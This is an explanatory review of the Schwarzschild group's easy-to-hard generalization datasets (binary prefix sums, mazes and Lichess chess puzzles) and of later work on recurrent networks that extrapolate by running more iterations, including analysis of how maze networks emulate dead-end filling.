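# Prefix sums, mazes and chess puzzles: the easy-to-hard generalization datasets of Schwarzschild and colleagues

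## What the three datasets contain and how they define difficulty

The easy-to-hard datasets are three collections of puzzles for testing whether a neural network trained only on easy problems can solve harder ones. Avi Schwarzschild, Tom Goldstein, Micah Goldblum and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, released them in 2021 with a free Python package. The collections contain running totals over strings of binary digits, mazes, and chess positions with a single best move. Each collection has graded levels of difficulty.

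*Easy-to-hard generalization* means solving problems harder than any in training. Machine-learning researchers usually test a network on examples from the same distribution as its training data. For example, a network trained on some photographs of cats and dogs has to sort other photographs of cats and dogs. In *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) observe that networks do well on such tests but often fail on harder problems. In their datasets, every test problem is larger or harder than every training problem, so the two distributions are disjoint and success requires *extrapolation*.

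Someone who can solve a small maze can solve a big one by the same method, given more time. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm*, the experimental companion to the datasets, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) ask whether a network can learn such a method instead of memorizing which answers go with which inputs. One use they have in mind is the case where nobody can train on the hard problems, as with people who practise on easy mathematics problems and then spend years on unsolved ones.

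Most neural networks are hard to run for longer on a harder problem. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. In a *feed-forward* network, every layer has its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the input passes through each layer once. The designer fixes the number of layers, called the depth, before training starts, so the network applies the same number of sequential steps to every problem, however hard it is.

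A *recurrent* network, in the sense that matters here, applies one block of layers again and again. (The term more often means a network that reads a sequence item by item; these take in the whole problem at once and then work on it repeatedly.) Schwarzschild (2023), in *Deep Thinking Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, writes such a network as

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x))).

Here p turns the problem x into an internal array of numbers, r is the repeated block, m is the number of times it runs, and h converts the final array into an answer. Each pass through r is an *iteration*. The parameters of r do not depend on m, so the network can run more iterations after training without new or retrained parameters. The group calls its networks of this form *deep thinking* (DT) networks. It compares them with feed-forward networks by *effective depth*, the number of layers with repeats included. Its first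 prefix-sum networks had one layer in p, four in r and three in h, so 10 iterations gave 1 + 4 × 10 + 3 = 44 layers, and 20 iterations would give 84.

### Prefix sums

A prefix sum is a running total. For the list [21, 43, 18], the prefix sums are [21, 64, 82]. The dataset uses strings of 0s and 1s and keeps each total modulo two, which is 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. In an example from Schwarzschild's dissertation, the string [1, 0, 1, 1] has running totals of 1, 1, 2 and 3, which become [1, 1, 0, 1] modulo two. The answer can be produced from left to right with one rule, which flips the previous answer bit where the input bit is 1 and copies it where the input bit is 0. This rule is the same for strings of any length, and short examples are enough to show it.

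For each length, the group's program generated 10,000 different random strings, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The dataset covers every length from 16 to 64 bits, plus 72, 128, 256 and 512. (Schwarzschild and colleagues give the number of lengths as 52, but their list has 53.) At 16 bits, the 10,000 strings are about 15% of all possible strings. At 32 bits, the usual training length, they are roughly one in 430,000, so memorizing strings would help little even on new strings of the same length.

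This task also makes the limit of a fixed depth easy to calculate. The group's prefix-sum networks use convolutional layers three positions wide, so each layer combines a position with its immediate neighbours, and information moves at most one position per layer. In a 44-layer network, the last output bit can depend only on the last 45 input bits. In a 512-bit string, the correct value of that bit depends on all 512 input bits, and the 467 out of reach are random. A feed-forward network of that depth can therefore only guess the last bit, however well it has been trained. A recurrent network with the same layers needs 127 iterations before the first input bit can influence the last output bit, which makes a correct answer possible but does not guarantee one.

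The measure of success is *exact-match accuracy*, the share of problems on which the whole answer is right. This measure gets stricter as the problems grow. A network that got each bit right 99% of the time, independently, would solve about 67% of 40-bit strings and under 1% of 512-bit strings. A sharp drop in accuracy on long strings can therefore come from a small error rate per bit as well as from having no method for solving them.

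An earlier version of the idea appears in Alex Graves's *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), where networks had to determine whether a string contained an odd number of ones, and difficulty was the number of bits that counted toward the answer. Graves's networks could vary how many steps they took. In the more successful ones, the number of steps grew roughly in line with difficulty, while networks that couldn't vary their steps made sharply more errors as difficulty rose. Graves wanted to use computation efficiently on one fixed mixture of problems. The Maryland group adapted the task to require the running parity at every position instead of one final bit, and moved the harder problems out of the training set.

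### Mazes

Each maze starts as a square lattice of points with an edge between every pair of neighbours. Schwarzschild and colleagues adapted their generating code from Hill's *Making a maze* (2017). The program repeatedly moves to a random unvisited neighbour, and when there is none, it backs up to the last point that still has one. It continues until it has visited every point. The edges it used form a *spanning tree*, which connects all the points and contains no loop. Those edges become corridors and the rest become walls.

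The group names its mazes by their size in cells, and both the points of the underlying lattice and the edges between them take up cells. A 9×9 maze comes from a 5×5 lattice, which has five points and four edges in each row, and 25 points and 40 edges in total. The open passages form a spanning tree, which on 25 points always has 24 edges, so 49 cells are open. The other 16 edges are walls, as are the 16 cells that lie diagonally between points. The program draws each cell as 2×2 pixels and adds a black border three pixels wide on every side, so an n×n maze makes an image 2n + 6 pixels across, or 24 for n = 9. Open cells are white, walls are black, and a red and a green square mark the two ends.

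Because the maze is a tree, exactly one route connects the start and the end. The program that builds the maze never steps onto a point it has already visited, so it never creates a loop, and two different routes between the same points would form one. The "shortest path" in the dataset's documentation is therefore the only path. The label is an image of the same size as the input with that path marked, and a maze counts as solved only if the network classifies every pixel correctly (576 pixels for a 9×9 maze, 15,376 for a 59×59 one).

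Other maze benchmarks lack this property. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses both the Maryland mazes, training on 9×9 and testing up to 201×201, and a set called Maze-Hard. Many Maze-Hard mazes have several equally short routes but a label that records only one, so a network can find a good route that doesn't match the label. The Maryland mazes avoid this problem because they have no loops, but networks trained on them do much worse on mazes with loops. The Maryland mazes also have a second regularity, which Schwarzschild and colleagues do not mention. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the start and end as randomly chosen, but Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues report in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* that the start always lies in a dead end, with one open neighbour.

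An early version of the *Easy to Hard Data* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, listed only "small" and "large" mazes, both as 32×32-pixel images. In the group's first experiments, the small mazes were 9×9, padded to fit, and the large ones were 13×13. Version 1.0.0 of the package, from August 2021, replaced them with new mazes generated to guarantee unique solutions. The current page lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test mazes at each odd size from 9 to 17, and 1,000 test mazes at each odd size from 19 to 37 and at 59.

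### Chess puzzles

The chess positions come from Lichess, a free chess server that uses Stockfish, a strong chess program, to search its users' games for positions in which one move is clearly better than every other. Lichess publishes these positions as puzzles. Schwarzschild and colleagues took about 1.5 million of them in 2021 and turned each into a 12×8×8 array, with one 8×8 board for each type of piece in each colour. Each board has a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. The first six boards always show the pieces of the player whose turn it is.

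The answer is another 8×8 board, with 1s on the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. If White's best move takes the queen from f3 to f7, those two squares hold the 1s. The answer doesn't mark which square is the origin, but the input shows this because only the origin holds one of the mover's own pieces. The network outputs a confidence for each of the 64 squares, and its move is correct only if the two highest-scoring squares both match the answer. There are 2,016 possible pairs of squares, so random guesses are almost never correct. Many puzzles continue for several moves, but the dataset keeps only the first.

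This encoding leaves out some information about the position and the move. Castling is legal only if neither the king nor the rook has moved before, and an en passant capture only right after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares. Both depend on the history of the game, which a picture of the board does not contain, and the group dropped them for convenience. A pawn that reaches the far side can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, but the two marked squares do not show which, so a puzzle that requires a knight has the same label as one where a queen would work. Lichess puzzles otherwise have a single best move, but Lichess makes an exception for checkmates in one, where several moves may win. The dataset stores only one of these moves, so a network that found another mate would score zero.

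The group used Lichess's puzzle ratings to measure difficulty. These work like chess players' Elo ratings, which rise after a win, fall after a loss, and change more when the result is a surprise. Lichess's *New Puzzles are here!* explains that the server treats every attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle. If the person finds the solution, the person gains points and the puzzle loses them; a mistake has the opposite effect. (The exact system is Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.) After enough attempts, the puzzle's rating settles near the point where a player with the same rating has an even chance of solving it. The group sorted its puzzles by rating and used the easiest 600,000, all rated below 1,385, for training and the next 100,000 for testing.

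### Two meanings of "hard"

For prefix sums and mazes, a harder problem is a bigger one. Schwarzschild and colleagues base this on the classical study of algorithms, which measures work by the size of the input. For mazes, they also had evidence from networks. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues had generated 180,000 mazes, split equally among 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13, and trained separate networks on each size. At any given effective depth, the networks did best on the smallest mazes and worst on the largest. Each network was tested on the same size it was trained on, so the gap cannot come from unfamiliarity, and bigger mazes do take more computation, at least for networks of this type.

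Larger mazes have longer solutions only on average, because the program places the ends without regard to distance and path lengths vary a good deal within each size. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026), which still uses the mazes and the chess puzzles, defines a harder problem as one whose shortest solution is longer. By that standard, a 13×13 maze with its ends side by side is easier than a 9×9 maze with a winding route. This definition seems better for a single maze, but it does not carry over to the chess data, where every answer is one move.

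Chess puzzles are rated by how hard people find them, and the input is an 8×8 board encoded as 768 numbers at every rating. Harder prefix sums and mazes, by contrast, differ mainly in having larger inputs. This difference affects what a network can carry over from easy problems to hard ones. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) trained small recurrent networks on prefix sums, chess and Sudoku. The networks that received the original problem only at the first step scored 0% on prefix sums in every configuration but kept some accuracy on chess and Sudoku. Labovich's explanation is that only prefix sums change input size between training and test, from 32 to 512 bits, so the internal states these networks have learned to settle into no longer fit.

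In *Can You Learn an Algorithm*, Schwarzschild and colleagues assume that chess puzzles with higher ratings need more memory or computation, but concede that the ratings "may be weak surrogates for algorithmic complexity". Two of the four sample puzzles in Lichess's documentation support this doubt. Both take the solver two moves, yet one is rated 998 and the other 1,760, which would put them on opposite sides of the 2021 split. Lichess also awards fewer points to people who pick puzzles by theme, because knowing that a position contains, say, a fork is a strong hint. So part of what makes a puzzle hard for a person is not knowing what to look for, and it is unclear whether more iterations would supply that knowledge. Still, ratings can be used where problems have no natural size. *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a later set of six benchmarks for language models, uses the results of people and models to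 grade mathematics, programming and reasoning questions as well as chess puzzles.

The step from easy to hard is also much smaller in chess than in the other two datasets. A researcher can train on 32-bit strings and test on 512-bit strings, which are sixteen times as long, or train on 9×9 mazes and test on 59×59 mazes. The default chess test set begins with the next puzzle after the training set ends, so a puzzle rated 1,384 counts as easy and one rated 1,386 counts as hard.

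## How networks solve harder puzzles by running longer

The deep thinking network f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x))) has three parts, all made of convolutional layers. The first part, p, turns each position of the puzzle into a list of numbers, its *features*. The output of r has the same shape as its input, so the network can repeat r any number of times. Then h reduces the features at each position to two scores, one for 0 and one for 1, and the network outputs the digit with the higher score. With m iterations, the network has 4m + 4 layers, or 44 for 10 iterations. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so a network trained on 9×9 mazes accepts larger mazes without any change.

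### Recurrent against feed-forward networks

In their first experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on strings of 40 and 44 bits. The recurrent networks solved about 25 to 35% of the longer strings when run for as many iterations as in training, and over 90% when run for more. They also trained networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes, where extra iterations raised accuracy from about half to over 70%. Extra iterations brought modest gains on chess.

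Extra iterations let information travel further, but this can't fully explain the improvement on prefix sums, because 44 layers are already enough for the first bit of a 44-bit string to affect the last. The networks seem to have learned a procedure that needs more steps for longer strings, so it doesn't finish when stopped at the training depth.

The recurrent networks had more layers at test time than the feed-forward networks they were compared with. To test whether this explained their advantage, the group trained feed-forward networks with 132 to 528 layers, and none solved more than 53% of the longer strings. Each extra feed-forward layer has its own parameters, which training fits only to 32-bit strings, whereas each extra iteration of a recurrent network reuses a block that has already proved useful. The prefix-sum averages include only runs that fitted the training data completely.

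### Overthinking and two remedies

The 2021 networks improved only up to a point, after which further iterations turned right answers into wrong ones, a problem called *overthinking*. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that networks trained on 32-bit strings also overthink on 24-bit strings, which are easier. The Maryland group had at first used the answer from the iteration where the network's confidence was highest, but this exit rule helped only slightly.

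In the original design, the puzzle enters the network only once, through p. After that, r receives only the features from its previous pass. Any distortion in them carries over to the next pass, and after hundreds of passes little of the original puzzle may be left. The first remedy, *recall*, joins the puzzle x to the current features φ at every iteration, so the block computes r([φ, x]) instead of r(φ). An additional convolutional layer returns the combined array to the shape of φ, which brings each iteration to five layers and the whole network to 5m + 4.

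The second remedy, *progressive loss*, changes the training. Ordinarily, the training program runs all m iterations, compares the output with the right answer, and works back through every iteration to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A network trained this way can come to depend on the iteration count, for instance by doing something useful only on the fifth pass. For progressive loss, the program does the following with each batch of puzzles:

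1. It draws a whole number n at random from 0 to m − 1, and then a whole number k from 1 to m − n.
2. It runs n iterations without recording how the parameters affected the result. This produces a partial solution.
3. It runs k more iterations from there and measures the error of the output.
4. It adjusts the parameters on the basis of those k iterations only.

With m = 30, for example, the program might draw n = 12 and k = 5. The network then has five iterations to improve whatever the first twelve left behind, and since n varies, a trick tied to one particular iteration is of little use. The full objective is a weighted sum,

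L = (1 − α) · L_full + α · L_progressive,

where L_full is the ordinary error after all m iterations. Bansal and colleagues set α by trial and error, at 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and only 0.01 for mazes.

The random starting point itself improves accuracy. On 512-bit strings, average accuracy was 97% with random n and 90% when the group always set n to 0. In a preliminary test of another objective, which put more weight on later iterations to discourage slow solutions, the networks solved 72% of the 512-bit strings. With the same objective, they solved 94% of 33×33 mazes and no 59×59 mazes.

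### Results on much larger puzzles

The group trained all its networks from 2022 with at most 30 iterations, on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the easiest 600,000 chess puzzles. The table shows the average exact-match accuracy that Bansal and colleagues measured for each design at its best iteration.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Next 100,000 chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
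| Plain DT | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| DT with progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| DT with recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| DT with both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall accounts for most of the gain on strings and mazes. Progressive loss alone helps little there, but it makes networks with recall faster and more dependable. On 512-bit strings, accuracy peaked at iteration 237 with progressive loss and at iteration 466 without it. On 59×59 mazes, progressive loss made up only 1% of the objective but reduced the spread between runs from 15 percentage points to less than one.

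Recall's extra layer also lowers the minimum number of iterations for a 512-bit string from 127 to 102. The first bit is 511 positions from the last. A network running m iterations has 5m + 4 layers, and each layer can carry information one position, so 101 iterations cover 509 positions and 102 cover 514. The best networks took a little over twice the minimum. On 32-bit strings, six iterations would have been enough for information from the first bit to reach the last.

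The group also ran the networks for 2,000 iterations, or 10,004 layers, on 100 mazes of size 201×201. The networks solved 74 of them. Their outputs for another 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and no output had more than seven. With 20,000 iterations, a network solved an 801×801 maze.

Recall also matters in a different type of network, the transformer, which is the architecture behind most language models. Labovich trained small transformers that apply one layer repeatedly. On 512-bit strings, they scored 0% without recall, while the best version with recall averaged 99.9% over ten runs. But recall does not guarantee extrapolation in these networks. When Labovich trained that same version with a learning rate ten times higher (the learning rate sets the size of each parameter adjustment), the average fell to 29%.

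### How dependable the results are

The averages in the table leave out some runs because Bansal and colleagues dropped every network that failed to reach 99% accuracy on its training data. This removed 6 of the 20 prefix-sum networks that had progressive loss but no recall, one in five of the maze networks with recall, and about half of all the chess networks. The filter did not use test results, and it is reasonable for testing whether a network that has mastered easy puzzles can solve hard ones. But someone who trains a single network is less likely to succeed than the table suggests. Reporting the best iteration also makes designs that overthink look better than they would in practice, because a user would have to know when to stop them.

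McLeish and Tran-Thanh (2023), in *[Re] End-to-End Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, repeated all the experiments in the main body of the 2022 paper, using 982 hours of GPU time. Their results matched the paper's except in the tests that disturb a network partway through, which they had to program themselves and then analysed further. They ran the original group's code for the accuracy figures, so their work confirms that the code produces the published results but would not reveal a problem in the code itself.

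Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) show the variation between runs more clearly in *NeuralSolver*. They trained ten networks of each kind with the original code. Those with recall and progressive loss averaged 100% on 512-bit strings but 91% on 59×59 mazes, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Nine nearly perfect runs and one at about 13% would give that maze average and standard deviation. Their own network, also called NeuralSolver, replaces the repeated block with one whose learned gates control which features each iteration keeps or overwrites. It solved every 59×59 maze in all ten runs, without progressive loss and with about a fifteenth of the parameters.

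### Forcing the network to settle

In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) traced the unreliable runs to layers that enlarge the features. They measured each layer's *spectral norm*, roughly the largest factor by which it can stretch its input, in 30 small prefix-sum networks with recall, and found that it was usually above 1. Even a slight enlargement compounds when it is repeated. Numbers that grow by 10% per iteration are about 190 million times larger after 200 iterations. In some runs, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

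Their remedy is to make the repeated block a *contraction*, which brings any two sets of features closer together. In symbols,

‖r(a, x) − r(b, x)‖ ≤ K ‖a − b‖, with K < 1,

where the bars measure distance and K is the *Lipschitz constant*. Such a process has to converge. If the first iteration moves the features by a distance d, the second moves them by at most Kd, the third by at most K²d, and so on. The whole journey is no longer than d/(1 − K), so the steps shrink towards zero and the features settle. They also settle in the same place from any starting point, because two different resting places would have to move closer together at the next iteration while both stayed where they were. This makes recall indispensable. Without x in every iteration, all puzzles of the same size would end in the same state and get the same answer.

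Bear and colleagues enforce the limit by dividing each layer's weights by an estimate of their spectral norm, and by using weighted averages instead of additions in the block's skip connections, which carry features past some of the layers. They keep K close to 1 because a strong contraction would erase information before it could cross the puzzle. After 100 iterations, at most 0.003% of a difference between two sets of features remains when K = 0.9, compared with up to 37% when K = 0.99.

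The constraint made small networks much more reliable. Bear and colleagues trained 30 networks with the constraint and 30 ordinary networks with recall, all with 32 features per position instead of the 400 the Maryland group had used. On 512-bit strings, 28 of the constrained networks exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 2 of the ordinary ones. The older design does well at its original width, so the advance is mainly for small networks. The guarantee is only that a network will settle, and it can settle on a wrong answer.

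When Bear and colleagues trained their constrained networks on 9×9 mazes, the networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes. Small mazes may allow too many such shortcuts, but the experiments did not test this. The researchers instead trained on 17×17 mazes and tested on 33×33, a much smaller increase than from 9×9 to 59×59.

### Changing the target instead of the network

Tran and colleagues propose a training method called DART (Distributional Adversarial Recurrent Training), which keeps the network with recall but changes the target it is trained to match. Normally, the target gives each position an all-or-nothing label, such as whether a pixel is on the path. DART adds a little random noise to the target, too little to change the answer. It also trains a second network, the *critic*, to give high scores to these noisy correct answers and low scores to the first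 network's outputs. The first network learns both to give the right answer and to score well with the critic.

For networks trained on 9×9 mazes and tested on 31×31 mazes, average accuracy rose from 73.9% to 99.9% with DART. The evidence is thin, though, because it seems to come from only two runs per method. The lower average and its spread match two runs at 47.9% and 99.9%, and the results list only two peak iterations for each chess method. This suggests that one of the two ordinary networks was already as good as those trained with DART. Label smoothing, a much simpler technique that moves a fixed share of each target towards an even split, reached 98.2%. DART may well prevent bad runs, but two runs per method are too few to establish how often.

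On chess, DART raised peak accuracy from 80.8% to 84.8%, and the peak came at about 30 iterations, the number used in training. Accuracy then collapsed for both kinds of network, and by iteration 50 the ordinary ones solved 0.9% of the puzzles and the DART ones 11.1%. In a sample of 512 puzzles, an ordinary network found the right move at some iteration for 85% of them, but it did not have the right move at the last iteration for any. All of these networks had recall, so recall alone does not prevent overthinking on chess. Progressive training prevented the collapse, and networks trained that way scored 83.5% at iteration 50 with or without DART. DART's advantage on chess therefore depends on stopping at the right moment. The chess figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Tran and colleagues trained on the easiest 500,000 puzzles instead of 600,000 and still tested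 on puzzles 600,000 to 700,000.

### The chess ceiling

Every method so far has stalled on chess. The best averages on puzzles just above the training range are 82.7% for the 2022 networks, 84.3% for NeuralSolver and 84.8% for DART. On harder puzzles, Bansal and colleagues saw "an apparent ceiling" but did not explain it. Bear and colleagues seem to have reached the same ceiling with their constrained networks.

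Bear and colleagues point out that their networks never reached 100% on the training puzzles, so failures on harder ones are unsurprising. That explanation fits the 2022 chess networks less well, because those that passed the filter solved over 99% of their training puzzles. However, they solved only about 94% of new puzzles from the same easy range, while prefix-sum networks with recall solved 100% of new strings at the training length. The chess networks therefore fall short of a general method even on easy puzzles, and they probably rely in part on patterns particular to their training positions.

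Tran and colleagues blame the networks' lack of search. A chess player considers a move, looks for the opponent's best reply, and rejects the move if the reply refutes it. Recurrent networks repeatedly refine one answer, and nothing in their design makes them generate alternatives, check them or backtrack. The explanation is plausible for puzzles that depend on a long forced sequence, though none of these experiments tested it by adding a search procedure.

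Another possibility is that extra iterations help less on chess. Recurrent networks beat feed-forward ones by about 20 points in the 2022 results, but by only 6 when Esteves and colleagues repeated the comparison (83.0% against 77.0%). The gap shrank mostly because the feed-forward networks did better, since the recurrent score was close to the original. Labovich found almost no gap between transformers that repeat one layer and transformers with 15 separate layers, which had over ten times as many parameters. After training on 40,000 puzzles rated below 1,600, the best of each kind solved about 41% of puzzles rated 1,600 to 2,000. Labovich calls chess "the least naturally iterative of the three" tasks, the third being Sudoku.

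## What the maze networks learned and where they fail

Chess accuracy has stalled, but networks with recall solve mazes far larger than any in training, which suggests that they may have learned an algorithm. This could mean that a network gives the right answer at every size, makes the same errors as a known algorithm, or goes through the same intermediate steps as one. A network can meet one of these standards and miss another. For example, it might give the same answers as a known algorithm but reach them in a different way.

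### Right answers at every size

In a study published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, Knutson and colleagues tested two networks that other groups had trained on 9×9 mazes. One was Bansal and colleagues' DT network with recall and progressive loss. The other was PI-Net, which Anil, Pokle and colleagues introduced in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022). PI-Net also has a repeated block and recall, but it uses a numerical solver to look for a *fixed point*, a set of features that the block leaves unchanged.

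The test set had 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9×9 to 99×99. The DT network solved all 1,000 mazes with 3,000 iterations. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but got worse above 59×59, and raising its limit from 1,000 to 3,000 iterations made no difference.

A network that solves 100 out of 100 mazes could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%. The 2022 networks failed on about a quarter of the 201×201 mazes, mostly by a single pixel. Each cell covers four pixels, so a one-pixel error is a flaw in the drawn path rather than a wrong turn. An exact algorithm would not make this error, but the networks seem to have a method that works on mazes of very different sizes.

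### How dead-end filling works

Plotting a network's output after every iteration suggests what method it learned. On a 33×33 maze, a DT network trained on 9×9 mazes first marks the dead ends as off the path and the start and end as on it. The marks then spread along the corridors, stopping at each junction until all but one of its branches are marked. The network then marks the junction as on the path if any of those branches is, and as off the path otherwise.

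This is close to *dead-end filling*, an algorithm that repeatedly blocks cells with only one open neighbour, except the start and end, until only the path is left. In the small maze below, the letters are cells and the lines are passages, with the start at a and the end at i.

```
a — b   c
    |   |
d — e — f
|   |
g   h — i
```

Cells c and g have one neighbour each, so the algorithm blocks them. Cells f and d then have e as their only open neighbour, so the algorithm blocks them next. Cell e still has two open neighbours, b and h, and the only dead ends left are the start and the end. The remaining cells form the solution, a–b–e–h–i.

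Adding a passage between g and h creates the loop d–e–h–g. The algorithm still blocks c and then f. But g now has two open neighbours, d and h, and d has e and g, so neither ever becomes a dead end. The algorithm stops with the correct path plus a detour through d and g. Dead-end filling fails on every maze that contains a loop, even one far from the path, because each cell on the loop always keeps two open neighbours and is never blocked.

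Part of the interest in these networks comes from research on *mesa-optimizers*, trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. A network that does dead-end filling technically qualifies, because it can connect any two marked points. But it can do nothing else, and a maze without loops has only one route between them, so the network is of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

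### The same errors, up to a point

On mazes without loops, every correct method gives the same answer, so a network's mistakes reveal more about its method than its correct answers do. Knutson and colleagues added loops by opening each remaining wall between neighbouring points with a fixed probability p. They compared the DT network with a dead-end-filling program on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and values of p. The two outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including many where both were wrong. Because there are many ways to get a maze wrong, these shared mistakes are strong evidence that the network does something very like dead-end filling. The network left the loops in its answers, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not change them. PI-Net's answers looked similar but often lacked parts of the path, so few of them matched the program's exactly.

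The networks no longer resemble dead-end filling when the start is moved out of a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to lie almost anywhere, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for the DT network and to 94% for PI-Net. More iterations did not help, and the share of failures stayed roughly the same on larger mazes. Dead-end filling handles such starts correctly. In the example without the loop, if the start is e instead of a, the algorithm blocks a, c and g, then b, f and d, and leaves the correct path e–h–i.

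The 72% figure understates the problem because some of the randomly chosen starts were still dead ends. If a fifth were dead ends and the network solved all of those mazes, it solved only 65% of the others.

One possible explanation is that the networks learned a shortcut. A start in a dead end has a single open neighbour, which is always on the path, so a network could learn to mark every open cell next to the start as part of the path and never be wrong in training. This would fit the observations that mistakes often lie at or next to the start and that accuracy falls as the start has more neighbours. But it would not explain why some answers lacked large parts of the path, and the researchers found no consistent pattern in the failures.

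### Do the training mazes start in dead ends?

Knutson and colleagues report that the mazes start at dead ends, which conflicts with the original description of randomly chosen endpoints. In *maze-dataset*, Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) describe the software that generated the mazes for the later tests and say its dead-end option exists to reproduce the original data exactly. Several of them also worked on the study by Knutson and colleagues, so their account is not independent confirmation.

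The accuracy figures suggest that mazes in the original dataset started only at dead ends, a constraint the original description probably left out. In the 2022 experiments, DT networks with recall and progressive loss solved 99.7% of new 9×9 mazes from that dataset. In the later test, the network scored 72% on mazes with random starts. It should have scored far higher if the original mazes had also had random starts.

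Counting the open neighbours of the red and green squares in the downloadable mazes would settle the matter. Both squares would need checking because Schwarzschild and colleagues call the red one the start, while Knutson and colleagues call the green one the start.

### Training with loops

If the networks fail on loops because they have never seen any, adding loops to the training mazes should help. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different values of p and tested them on mazes of various sizes and loop densities. Even p = 0.01 raised overall accuracy sharply, especially for the DT network. A 9×9 maze has 16 walls that can open, so at p = 0.01 about 15% of the training mazes contain a loop.

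Larger values of p raised overall accuracy further, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. The DT network trained without loops had solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Some of the overall gain was expected, because most test mazes had loops and the new training data resembled them more closely. The researchers suspect that the DT network switched to a different kind of method, but they could not match its answers to any known algorithm.

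The task itself may explain the weaker extrapolation. Without loops, a network only has to work out whether a branch leads to the start or the end. With loops, it has to compare the lengths of different routes, and large mazes have longer routes than any in training. None of the experiments tested this explanation.

### Recovering from the wrong state

Bansal and colleagues also studied the networks' method by disturbing them partway through solving 13×13 mazes. In one test, they replaced all the features with zeros. In another, they ran the network on one maze for 50 iterations and inserted the resulting features while it was solving a different maze. Networks with recall and progressive loss still solved every maze, while networks without recall solved none. The successful networks needed about 22 iterations on average when undisturbed, about the same after the erasure, and 29 after the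 swap.

Networks with recall also adapted when the group moved the end of a maze two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations. On prefix sums, the group flipped one input bit after the network had finished a 48-bit string. The network recovered faster when the flipped bit was closer to the end. Flipping a bit reverses every answer bit from that position on, so a correction that spreads from left to right would produce this pattern. Many other methods would produce a similar pattern, because information can move only five positions per iteration in these networks.

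Anil and colleagues turned this kind of recovery into a general measure. They call a network *path independent* if, for a given problem, it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any initial state. For example, repeatedly applying the rule x → (x + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any starting number. The rule x → x + 1 is not path independent, because its result depends on the starting number.

To measure path independence, researchers run a network on several problems, swap the final features between problems, and run it again. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new features for each problem, where 1 means they point in the same direction. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 had an accuracy of 100%, and one with a score of 0.32 had an accuracy of 87%. On 64-bit prefix sums, a network with a score of 0.99 had an accuracy of 100%, and one with a score of 0.62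 had an accuracy of 67%. Across different depths and training settings, networks with higher scores tended to be more accurate on a mixture of easy and hard problems, provided they ran for long enough.

This correlation could have come from another property that improves both. To test this, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both the score and the accuracy, as did varying the number of iterations. Penalizing networks for reaching similar states from different starting points lowered both. These results support a causal link on prefix sums, although the training changes may have had other effects.

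Path independence makes a network's answers consistent, but not necessarily correct. Anil's group trained PI-Net with random starting states and varying numbers of iterations to encourage path independence, but it still fails on mazes with loops.

### Fixed points, cycles and intermediate steps

Bansal and colleagues concluded that their networks with recall converge to a fixed point, because the features changed less and less from one iteration to the next. Knutson and colleagues ran the DT network for much longer and examined iterations 3,001 to 3,400. It reached a fixed point on 15 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and on none of 500 larger mazes, which went up to 59×59. It alternated between two states on 79 of the 9×9 mazes and on 88 to 100 of every 100 larger ones. In the remaining runs, the features moved around one or two closed loops. PI-Net reached a fixed point every time.

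The alternation between two states did not hurt accuracy. The DT network solved all the mazes in the size test, while PI-Net missed some of the largest. Two different states can give the same answer because only the higher of the two final scores at each pixel counts. When a network alternates between them, the change per iteration levels off at the distance between the two states and never reaches zero. A program that runs until the features stop changing would never finish, so it should check whether the answer has stopped changing instead. Anil and colleagues had already allowed for cycles in their definition, and one of their maze networks reached 99.98% accuracy despite ending in a cycle.

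The evidence that the DT network follows the same steps as dead-end filling is weaker than the evidence from its errors. The plots of its output fit, but the network's features usually keep changing after dead-end filling would have run out of dead ends and stopped. Dead-end filling also never reopens a blocked cell. If it started from the solution to a different maze, most of the correct path would already be blocked and would stay so, yet the network recovers from such a swap. Knutson and colleagues claim only that the network emulates the algorithm's outputs, and they cite earlier work by the Maryland group for some evidence about the steps.

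### Is this goal misgeneralization?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only on the training data. In a maze without loops, finding the shortest path and removing every dead end give the same answer, so the training labels fit both tasks equally well. In a maze with a loop, the answers differ, and the DT network removes the dead ends almost perfectly instead of finding the shortest path.

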